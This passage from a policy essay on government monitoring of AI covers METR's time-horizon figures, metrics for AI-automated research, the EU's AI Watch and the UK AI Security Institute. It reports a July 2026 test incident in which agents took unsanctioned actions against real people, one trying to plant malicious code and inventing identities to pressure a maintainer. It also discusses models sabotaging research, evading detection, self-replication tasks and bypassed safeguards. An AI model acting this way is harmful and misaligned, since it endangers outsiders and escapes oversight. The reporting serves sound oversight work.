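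*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models then advanced beyond what the tasks could reliably measure. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Little more than three months later, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks.

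METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the collection in November. The full title of the new report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), ends "and are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press account that the newest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

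The level of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. In a note on its modelling, METR (2026) said that correcting for errors in the human times might shorten the leading models' horizons by about 30%, and that it could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. With a doubling time of four months, a 30% error puts the published figure about two months ahead of the true one, and a 60% error puts it a little over five months ahead. That is accurate enough for a government deciding whether to prepare this year or next. A more serious problem is that the errors probably inflate the most capable models' results, which would also exaggerate recent growth.

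The figure has several other weaknesses for official use. *how to game the metr plot* notes that the original collection had only 14 tasks of one to four hours and that their topics were public, so a developer could train for them, even by accident. Each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR has limited staff. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* at one point listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a figure. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight.

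The biggest dispute is over what AI does in real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that charts built on benchmarks badly overstate what AI does inside companies, and there is some good evidence for this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the working-week figure also refers to about 50% success, the gap is at least tenfold. Some of the gap may come from how METR counts hours, since its contractors start out knowing nothing about the project and take longer than an employee would. But some of it is probably real, because METR's main tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check.

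The November update supports Naam on this point. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Yet OpenAI's own success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March and doubled in seven months. The benchmarks seem to exaggerate how much AI can do in practice, but they correctly show that it is improving fast. A government would do well to collect both kinds of figure.

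### Incidents

Most of the evidence about an incident is in the developer's logs, as it was in the Medicare case. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record every attempt by an AI system to subvert their research, such as by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating a test result. Each record would give the time, the task, the model and its degree of autonomy, how the company detected the attempt, how severe it was, and whether the model seemed to be pursuing a goal or to have misunderstood its instructions. The same format would also work for recording a break-in at a government website.

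A rising count of incidents is hard to interpret, because a company that searches its logs more thoroughly will find more of them. Models may also try to avoid detection. Officials should therefore ask how many runs the company searched, what method it used, and how many incidents it found. Otherwise the most careful company will look the most dangerous. Barnett would also give legal protection to employees who report what their employer has left out.

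### AI research done by AI

Automating AI research could make every other indicator go out of date faster. A government also depends on developers more for this indicator than for any other, because the work happens on their computers, often with models that nobody else can use.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads", under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. A yearly survey could have missed nearly all of this rise. But Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. These models might favour work like their own, and switching to a different model could change the index even if the work stayed the same. An outside body could test for this by having people, or another developer's model, rate a random sample. Even perfect ratings would not measure how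 much faster the research was going, because a model might lead many tasks that were not delaying it.

In its assessment, METR tried to measure the speed of progress using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

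Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to data from models Anthropic had not yet released. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that someone looking only at the public models could still have claimed that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. An agency that could examine only released models would have had the same limited evidence.

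Asking employees is easier but works badly. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People may well misjudge their own speed, and faster individual work does not speed up the whole company equally if everyone is waiting for the same chips. Six months earlier, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing.

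Even a good measurement can reach the public in a misleading form. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's risk report for August. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version said it was plausible that the overall effect exceeded 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

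Anthropic also removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but a much weaker one against sharing them with a government that can keep them secret.

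Chan and colleagues propose such a confidential arrangement. They set out 14 metrics and pick four as promising for reports to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

| Metric | What a rise would suggest | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in major decisions, such as launching a training run | AI is helping to direct the research as well as carry it out | Staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations |
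| Attempts by AI to subvert the research | The company needs closer supervision of its models | Better detection also raises the count |
| Share of compute spent running models internally | AI is doing more of the daily work | Newer models may use more compute for the same work |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Machines are replacing researchers | A larger training run or dearer chips have the same effect |

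A combination of these measures could be convincing, though no single one would be. For example, a government would have good reason to send in inspectors if AI took part in more of a company's major decisions while the company found more defects in AI-written work. Headcount is less useful than it looks, because a company may hire more researchers while AI makes each of them more valuable.

Cost is not a strong objection to such monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's assessment took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews. A government that wanted to repeat it every quarter at five developers would need about a dozen people with the same skills, and either the developers' consent or a legal right of entry. OpenAI says the law should require laboratories to track and publish indicators of this kind.

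### Deciding in advance what would matter

Few of these proposals specify at what level of a metric a government should act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level of its automation metrics that would trigger limits. The paper also finds that none of those metrics measures how well staff still understand the work, so a company could report every figure accurately while losing its ability to spot a model's mistakes.

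Barnett doubts that anyone can set the right level yet. Nobody knows how capable a model must be to start a series of dangerous successors, or can predict before training what a model will be able to do, so he advises governments to act before the evidence is clear. But this argument would have justified the same restrictions several years ago, and would justify them several years from now, whatever the indicators showed. It is more persuasive for cheap and reversible steps, such as counting chips or sending in inspectors, than for a halt. For those steps, a government can choose a provisional trigger, such as a doubling in the pace of a developer's progress, and revise it later. Without a trigger, its monitoring would have the same weakness as NIST's face recognition tests, in which no result could lead to a decision.

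## The European Commission's AI Watch and national observatories

The European Commission, the EU's executive, started AI Watch in December 2018, more than two and a half years before Whittlestone and Clark published their proposal. AI Watch did much of what they later recommended. Its staff were government scientists who worked from patents, research papers and company records, and needed no special access to AI developers. Its results give an idea of how much a government can learn from such sources, and how quickly.

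### Origins and tasks

The Commission promised in April 2018 to monitor AI systematically. The promise, as quoted in *AI Watch* (Annoni, 2019), covered member states' policies, the uptake of AI, its impact on labour markets, and AI capabilities, which the Commission planned to track with benchmarks and an index. In December, the Commission and the member states published a Coordinated Plan on AI and assigned AI Watch to monitor how they carried it out. *Annexes to COM(2018)795* (European Commission, 2018) set a target of €20 billion a year in public and private investment in AI.

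AI Watch belonged to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, which worked on it with the Commission's digital policy department. *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report* (Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues, 2020) lists twelve tasks, each with a named leader, including mapping AI research and industry, collecting national strategies, estimating Europe's share of the robotics market and studying the use of AI in public services. The report's thirteen authors all came from the JRC's Digital Economy Unit, and they thank about as many colleagues from the unit, though some of these people may have worked on AI Watch only part-time. A steering group with representatives of all 28 member states met twice in 2019 to give guidance and check information about their countries. AI Watch therefore had the connection to policymakers that Whittlestone and Clark thought such bodies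 were most likely to lack.

### Defining AI in order to count it

AI Watch first had to decide what to count. The official classification of industries has no code for AI companies as it does for bakeries, and many firms that develop AI are mainly carmakers or banks.

Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues (2020), in *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence*, went through 55 policy, research and market documents, with definitions dating from 1955 to 2019. They complain that most definitions describe an ideal rather than something measurable. Four features kept recurring: an AI system perceives its environment, processes information, makes decisions and pursues a goal. Samoili and colleagues adopted a definition with all four, written by an expert group that the Commission had appointed. But nobody can search a patent database for systems that perceive their environment, so they also needed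 a list of keywords. They built it in five steps:

1. They searched Scopus, a database of scientific literature, for articles from 2005, 2009 and 2017 that mentioned artificial intelligence, and picked out 137 specialised journals.
2. Those journals had published 25,600 papers in the three years, with 57,850 different keywords. They took the 300 most frequent keywords from each year and removed the generic ones.
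3. They added common terms from companies' descriptions of their business.
4. They ran a topic model, a program that sorts documents into themes according to which words occur together, on about 64,000 descriptions of research and industrial activity. It found six themes, and they added the most typical words of each.
5. They asked outside experts what was missing, and then added terms on reasoning and on ethics.

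Some of the keywords, such as "deep learning" and "face recognition", count as AI on their own. Others, such as "clustering" and "industrial robot", count only if a core AI term appears with them, because many industrial robots contain no AI.

A keyword list built from past papers is slow to include new methods. The keywords for machine learning and language processing include "chatbot" and "support vector machine", but neither "language model" nor "transformer", the design on which OpenAI had based GPT-2 a year earlier. These omissions probably had little effect on the count of firms, since a company working on language models would usually mention deep learning too, but they make the method poor at detecting important new inventions. Samoili and colleagues intended to revise the list regularly, and a second edition, the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence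 2.0*, incorporated the legal definition from the proposed AI Act.

### Mapping firms, institutes and patents

The JRC designed its mapping method, the techno-economic segments approach, for technologies that cut across the standard classifications. Analysts search four kinds of record for AI keywords: descriptions of firms whose main business is AI, patent applications, papers at leading AI and robotics conferences, and research projects funded by the EU. They then identify the organisations behind the records and sort these "players" by country, type and theme.

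Suppose a maker of hospital equipment in Lyon applies for a patent on reading X-rays with deep learning. The search finds the application, and France's total rises by one firm. If a university in Milan is a co-applicant, the map also gains an Italian research institute and a link between it and the French firm. The JRC uses such links to work out which countries are well connected in AI research.

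*AI Watch Index 2021* (Righi, Pineda León and colleagues, 2022) groups its results into 22 indicators under five headings: the overall landscape, industry, research and development, technology, and society. It presents the indicators as a collection and discusses each one separately. A ministry could therefore see that the EU was second only to the United States in frontier research papers but well behind both the US and China in patents, which a single overall score would have hidden. The design published in the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch Index* (2021) also had a heading for AI in the public sector, including government purchases, but the finished index left it out.

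One of the indicators measures how far a region specialises in a theme:

*Comparative advantage* = the theme's share of the region's AI activities ÷ the theme's share of the world's AI activities

A result above 1 means that this kind of AI makes up a larger share of the region's AI activity than of the world's. The EU scored above 1 in AI services, such as software and platforms sold to other firms, even though the US held a larger share of the world's AI services. Because each region's shares add up to 100%, every region must score above 1 in something unless its mix of activities is identical to the world's. An industry ministry can therefore use the indicator to see what its country's firms concentrate on, but a high score does not mean that they are ahead of firms elsewhere.

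### What the figures showed

Righi and colleagues counted players for the whole period from 2009 to 2020.

| Region | AI players | Players per €1 billion of GDP | Firms with AI as main business and AI patent applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13,770 | 0.79 | 233 |
| China | 11,362 | 0.62 | 226 |
| EU | 5,933 | 0.34 | 43 |

The EU's position depends heavily on what one counts. It had 43% as many players as the US, but only 18% as many firms that both specialised in AI and applied for patents. Righi and colleagues acknowledge that the count of players gives a small start-up the same weight as a multinational. They also warn that much of China's total comes from patent applications, which government subsidies and low standards had inflated. They left EU-funded projects out of the world comparison, although including them would have nearly doubled the number of European players.

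In their account of Brexit, they say in one place that Britain had more than half the players in the 28-country EU, and in another that it had about 40% of the firms. These figures cannot both be right, because firms made up more than 85% of players in every region. The loss was large on either figure, and Science Business featured it prominently in its report on the index.

The investment figures needed even more interpretation. Dalla Benetta, Sobolewski and Nepelski (2021), in *AI Watch*, estimated that the EU invested between €7.9 billion and €9 billion in AI in 2019, 39% more than in 2018, and that the public sector supplied 41% of it. They counted spending on skills, data and equipment as well as research and development, which made up only 10% of the total, so a narrower definition would have produced a far smaller figure. They projected that similar growth would bring the total to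 €22.4 billion by 2025, comfortably above the target. This fits a rise of roughly €2.4 billion a year, whereas growth of 39% a year would have brought the total to about €60 billion.

### How old the figures were

The Commission announced the index in March 2022.

| Figure | Latest data | Published | Difference in calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment, first report | 2019 | 2021 | 2 |
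| AI investment, in the index | 2019 | 2022 | 3 |
| Number of players | 2020 | 2022 | 2 |
| Performance of AI on benchmarks | 2021 | 2022 | 1 |

The count of players was about 15 months old when it came out, measured from the end of 2020. The age of the data was not always obvious. The index's summary states that investment had risen in every member state "in the last year", and only the main text explains that this meant from 2018 to 2019. An official who read the summary in 2022 could easily have thought it meant 2021.

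How much a 15-month delay matters depends on how fast the subject changes. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, as METR found, it grows more than fourfold in 15 months. The number of master's degrees that teach AI changes much more slowly.

Some of the figures also did not show change over time, such as a single total of players for 2009 to 2020, which could not show whether Europe was catching up towards the end. The index was more useful to an industry ministry on robotics, where it counted new firms each year. The number founded annually in the EU rose until 2015 and then levelled off at around 300.

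### Observatories in Germany and Italy

National observatories had narrower interests. On 3 March 2020, the German labour ministry, which was also responsible for policy on jobs, launched the Observatory for Artificial Intelligence in Work and Society. AI Watch had begun talks with the observatory before the launch about ways to combine their work.

The management school of the Politecnico di Milano, a university, runs Italy's AI observatory, along with others on subjects such as digital health, financial technology and farming. By the time Desruelle and colleagues wrote their report, the AI observatory had carried out two national surveys of AI uptake.

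A survey of this kind can find organisations that use AI without developing it, which the JRC's map misses. A hospital that buys software for reading X-rays, for example, files no patent and publishes no paper, so it doesn't appear on the map, but it can report its use of the software in a questionnaire. A labour ministry is likely to care more about who uses AI than about who makes it. However, the university has no policy of its own to apply the results to, whereas the German ministry could act on what its observatory found.

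Governments also had an interest in comparing themselves with one another. AI Watch and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collected the EU members' national AI strategies and published them in February 2020 on AI Watch's site and the OECD's AI Policy Observatory. That summer the European Commission's *AI Observatories* (2020) invited countries to register any observatory they had or planned, so that AI Watch could publish a list.

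### Were these the right things to measure?

This work would have been of little use to someone worried about frontier models. A company about to train the world's most powerful model would have been one of more than 30,000 players. AI Watch did track capabilities through the AIcollaboratory, an online platform that recorded how AI systems performed on different tests, and the index showed improvement between 2016 and 2021 on every task it examined. But these were published results, so they did not cover unreleased models.

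Defenders of observatories can reply that labour and industry ministries needed the figures they got. Bulgaria would not have learned from testing an unreleased model that few of its degree courses covered AI, nor would the Commission have learned how much of Europe's AI activity depended on its grants. The finding about grants was directly relevant to a spending decision. Righi and colleagues pointed out that nobody knew whether the organisations brought in by EU projects would stay active once the money ended.

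This answers the complaint about frontier models well, but it means the figures have to be good enough for those ministries, and some were not. The index counted only courses taught in English, so a country that teaches AI mostly in its own language would look worse than it was. Investment data from 2019 were of limited help to a minister preparing a budget in 2022. A statistics office may be better placed to measure AI adoption, since it already surveys firms every year. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, prepared questions on AI for its 2021 survey of businesses.

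The figures also did not lead to well-coordinated policy. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) found that the EU's investment targets were too vague, that the Commission had not updated them, and that its coordination with member states had had limited effects. Science Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reported that the Commission also lacked an "accurate overview" of the AI projects the EU had funded. The auditors were judging the Commission's whole AI policy, which AI Watch could not have fixed alone. But AI Watch had an official target to measure against and regular contact with every member state, so poor links to policymakers cannot fully explain the weak coordination.

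### After AI Watch

AI Watch lasted four years, although Whittlestone and Clark had expected government programmes to be steady. It stopped operating in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Commission's *AI Watch* page still offers the interactive dashboards, with a warning that the data have not changed since 2020.

The JRC continued to work on AI, covering a wider range of subjects, and now publishes its research through a Scientific AI Hub. According to the European Commission's *About AI Watch*, JRC teams track the use of AI in fields such as science, healthcare and public administration, assess risks, and develop advice on adopting AI in a trustworthy way. They still use AI Watch's methods to monitor uptake in particular sectors. In June 2025 the JRC also published a study of generative AI across the EU, which covered sectors from education to cybersecurity (Digital Policy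 Alert, *European Commission's Joint Research Centre adopted the generative Artificial Intelligence outlook report*, 2025).

The JRC supplies research and advice for the supervision of AI. It says its scientific input helped make the AI Act possible, but the EU AI Office holds the powers over companies that develop general-purpose models. The JRC published AI Watch's keywords and methods, so others could repeat its searches to see whether Europe has caught up since 2020. They would first have to add "language model", which is missing from the original keyword list.

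## The UK AI Security Institute

In April 2023, the year after AI Watch stopped operating, the British government announced a body that would test the most advanced AI models instead of counting papers and patents. It gave the body, the Frontier AI Taskforce, an initial £100 million. On 2 November 2023, at the close of an international summit on AI at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government turned the taskforce's research team into UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, stayed in the science and technology department (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

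### The mandate

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", which is close to the problem Whittlestone and Clark had started from. The institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. Its first evaluations would cover misuse by criminals and other attackers, harms to society such as manipulation and biased outputs, the strength of safeguards, and abilities that might let a system escape human control.

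The institute evaluates AI systems but does not regulate them. It does not declare any system safe, and it takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

Ministers gave two reasons for doing the work inside government. The first was that most evaluations took place within the companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. The second was that tests bearing on national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. Whittlestone and Clark had mentioned the second reason only in a footnote.

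### Money, staff and a new name

The £100 million was the taskforce's initial funding, not a yearly budget. In November 2023 the government promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money, but did not specify the yearly amount. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that the institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million (£60 million) a year.

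In a progress report in early 2024, the AI Safety Institute measured its staff by their combined years of experience with frontier AI, which had risen from 150 in November to 168 in January. This shows expertise better than a headcount would, but one person with ten years' experience counts as much as five people with two years each. A year later Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that had taken office in July 2024, claimed that Britain had the largest government team in the world working on AI capabilities and risks.

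Kyle made the claim at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, where he renamed the institute. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would no longer work on bias, which the 2023 mandate had included, or look at freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". He was largely right, since ten months later the institute was still publishing research on political persuasion and on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. But it had dropped bias, one of the main subjects of Whittlestone and Clark's proposal.

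### How a test result reaches a minister

Each round of monitoring begins when a developer gives the institute access to a model through an API, which lets the institute's programs send the model tasks and receive its answers. Staff then choose tests based on what they want to measure. They check scientific knowledge with questions that a program can mark, and grade longer work, such as plans for an experiment, against a list of requirements. To learn whether a model helps people, they compare volunteers who can use it with others who have only the internet. To test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, they build simulated networks called ranges.

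They usually run each task ten times, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They calculate a success rate for each task, average these rates, and estimate the uncertainty of the average:

*SE* = *s* ÷ √*n*

Here *SE* is the standard error, *s* is the standard deviation of the success rates across tasks, and *n* is the number of tasks. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.08, or eight percentage points. Running each of the 25 tasks more times would barely reduce it, whereas using 100 tasks would halve it.

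In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises in finding hidden flags. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking full control of the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

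A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to an institute post quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had finished it before.

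Both ranges are easier than many real networks because they have no human defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses once given access to the network. It said it could not tell how the model would perform against good defences.

Harder tests take time to build, and models can soon solve them. The institute spent five months on a range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research but has no human defence team. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The staff had expected the range to last for months, and the attempt used only about $50 worth of tokens, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni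 yapay zeka modeli* reported.

The institute shares its results with developers, who can fix weaknesses before release, and with the rest of government. Until December 2025, few results reached anyone else. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, received the Zero Energy findings before he spoke about AI in Parliament on 30 November 2026, and the institute published them the next day. OpenAI had released the model two weeks earlier, with stricter safeguards than the version the institute had tested.

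Burnham also received a letter dated 29 November from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. On 30 November he read parts of it to a committee of MPs, including the directors' belief, which they called highly uncertain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute clearly has the connection to policymakers that Whittlestone and Clark considered essential.

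But the letter's warning depended partly on figures that testing models could not have provided. According to Inc. Russia, the directors reported that each OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors acknowledged that much of this evidence came from the companies' own estimates.

### The *Frontier AI Trends Report*

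The closest the institute has come to the public monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark proposed is the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. Most of its charts show the best score any model had reached by each date, so they rise whenever a new model beats the record. Some of the main results are:

| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
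|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10%, early 2024 | 50%, 2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Success on simplified tasks a model would need to copy itself | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Biology answers, compared with those of people with PhDs | About 40% worse, 2022 | Up to 60% better, 2025 |
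| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. The improvement in safeguards shown in the last row was largely confined to certain developers and to biological misuse. More capable models were not reliably better protected, and protection seemed to depend on how much effort the developer had put into it.

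The studies of people are more directly relevant to harm than test scores. In one, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with those who used only the internet. (The institute gives a range of 2.8 to 7.9, presumably the 95% confidence interval.) Another study was more reassuring. About 13% of eligible British voters had used chatbots to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, but in an experiment chatbots spread false political beliefs no more than ordinary internet searches did.

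The report covers models released up to October 2025, so its newest information was about two months old, compared with about 15 months for AI Watch's count of players. The institute could also include results from unreleased models and from models without their usual safeguards.

The institute does not name the model or company behind each result. A hospital choosing between two chatbots can learn that some models have much weaker safeguards than others, but not which ones. This rules out the rankings that Whittlestone and Clark hoped would make companies compete. Anonymity may make developers more willing to cooperate, though the institute did name Anthropic's and OpenAI's models when it published its cyber results in 2026.

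The institute acknowledges that its figures may understate what models can do, since it often cannot train them further and does not always build the best tools for them. It may also have underestimated the speed of progress, because it tested updated versions of some older models but plotted their scores at the original release dates, which makes the early models look better than they were. It plans regular editions, which will need to repeat some of the same tests for readers to compare one year with another.

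### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's cyber tests took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. Staff were comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs, and the actions occurred in 10 of those runs. As usual in the institute's cyber tests, the agents had live internet access and the developers' cyber filters were off.

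In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. In some runs, a mistake in the agent's instructions also led it to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents sometimes behaved the same way when their instructions were correct. The institute does not know whether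 the agents understood that the people they were dealing with were real.

The behaviour began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the agents live, and the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine three days later. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alarm. The institute had published its account by 5 August, when the programmer Simon Willison linked to it on his blog (Willison, 2026). By comparison, OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it.

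The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It said staff would now have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and that it was adding tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It also began searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour and planned an outside review by METR.

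### Access by consent

The institute could run these tests only because Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to them. In 2023 the leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their models, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute. Developers still cooperate voluntarily and are free to stop. They now provide some models before release and let the institute switch off certain filters. They have also shared figures on how they use AI in their own research.

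In September 2026 the institute did not get access to at least one important model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company had made available only to a group of American organisations. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the institute until US officials had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

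On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the only one he named. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

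If every American developer refused to cooperate, the AI Security Institute could still test products on sale with their safeguards on. It could also test open-weight models without asking permission, because anyone can download their parameters. The institute found that two leading open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing open-weight models would therefore give ministers a rough idea of what closed models could do, but several months late.

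### Should the law require access?

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but argue that its way of working is under threat because it relies on the companies' goodwill. A legal right of access would stop developers from withdrawing a model whenever a test became inconvenient, and could also cover models that companies use internally. The institute's directors warned Burnham that governments risk learning late what these models can do.

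The Mythos 5.1 case supports this argument less than it seems to, because Anthropic was following a request from its own government, which a British law could not have overridden. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. A legal right would be more useful against a company that wanted British customers but chose not to cooperate.

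Legally requiring companies to hand over models might also reduce the help they give the institute. De Zoete attributes its access to trusted relationships, and a company that did only what the law required might hand over a model without explaining how to get the best performance from it. After the July incident, developers could also reasonably object to handing over models without filters, at least until the institute has shown that its new controls work. But a law could set minimum requirements and leave room for closer cooperation. It could also require the institute to meet security standards before it receives a model.

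Ministers have so far chosen not to create such a right. In May 2026 Narayan told the House of Commons that the government relied on the institute, a growing industry of private AI testers, and regulation at the point where people use AI. By October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The government was also considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, might cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She said that even the duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators of essential services that an AI system had attacked.

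Parliament has mostly pressed the government through questions and committees. In March 2026, for example, a parliamentary question concerned how the institute gets systematic information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure. That October, Taylor (2026) described the institute in *The UK's AI Security Institute* as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

Burnham's aims in his speech to MPs on 30 November were more ambitious than his legal proposals. He wanted independent verification of how companies develop AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, and hoped to secure an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In the meantime, the institute planned to publish draft standards, also voluntary, on monitoring models and on openness about automated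 research.

### Why the institute survived

The Conservatives had promised to fund the institute until the end of the decade if it was still needed, which gave Labour a plan to continue but also a way to cut the money. Labour had other reasons to keep the institute. Kyle presented it as part of national security, which he called the main job of any government, and moved it away from disputes about bias and free speech. He also argued that people would use AI more readily if they trusted it, which would help the economy. Because the institute could not fine companies or block their products, ministers could keep it without confronting the AI industry.

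Its results probably also helped. Ministers could point to tests that few other governments could run, and the institute gave Britain a role in international discussions of AI even though the largest AI developers were American. No published decision shows how much each reason counted. The emphasis on security seems especially important, because it gave the institute allies in the defence and intelligence services and a purpose that both main parties supported.

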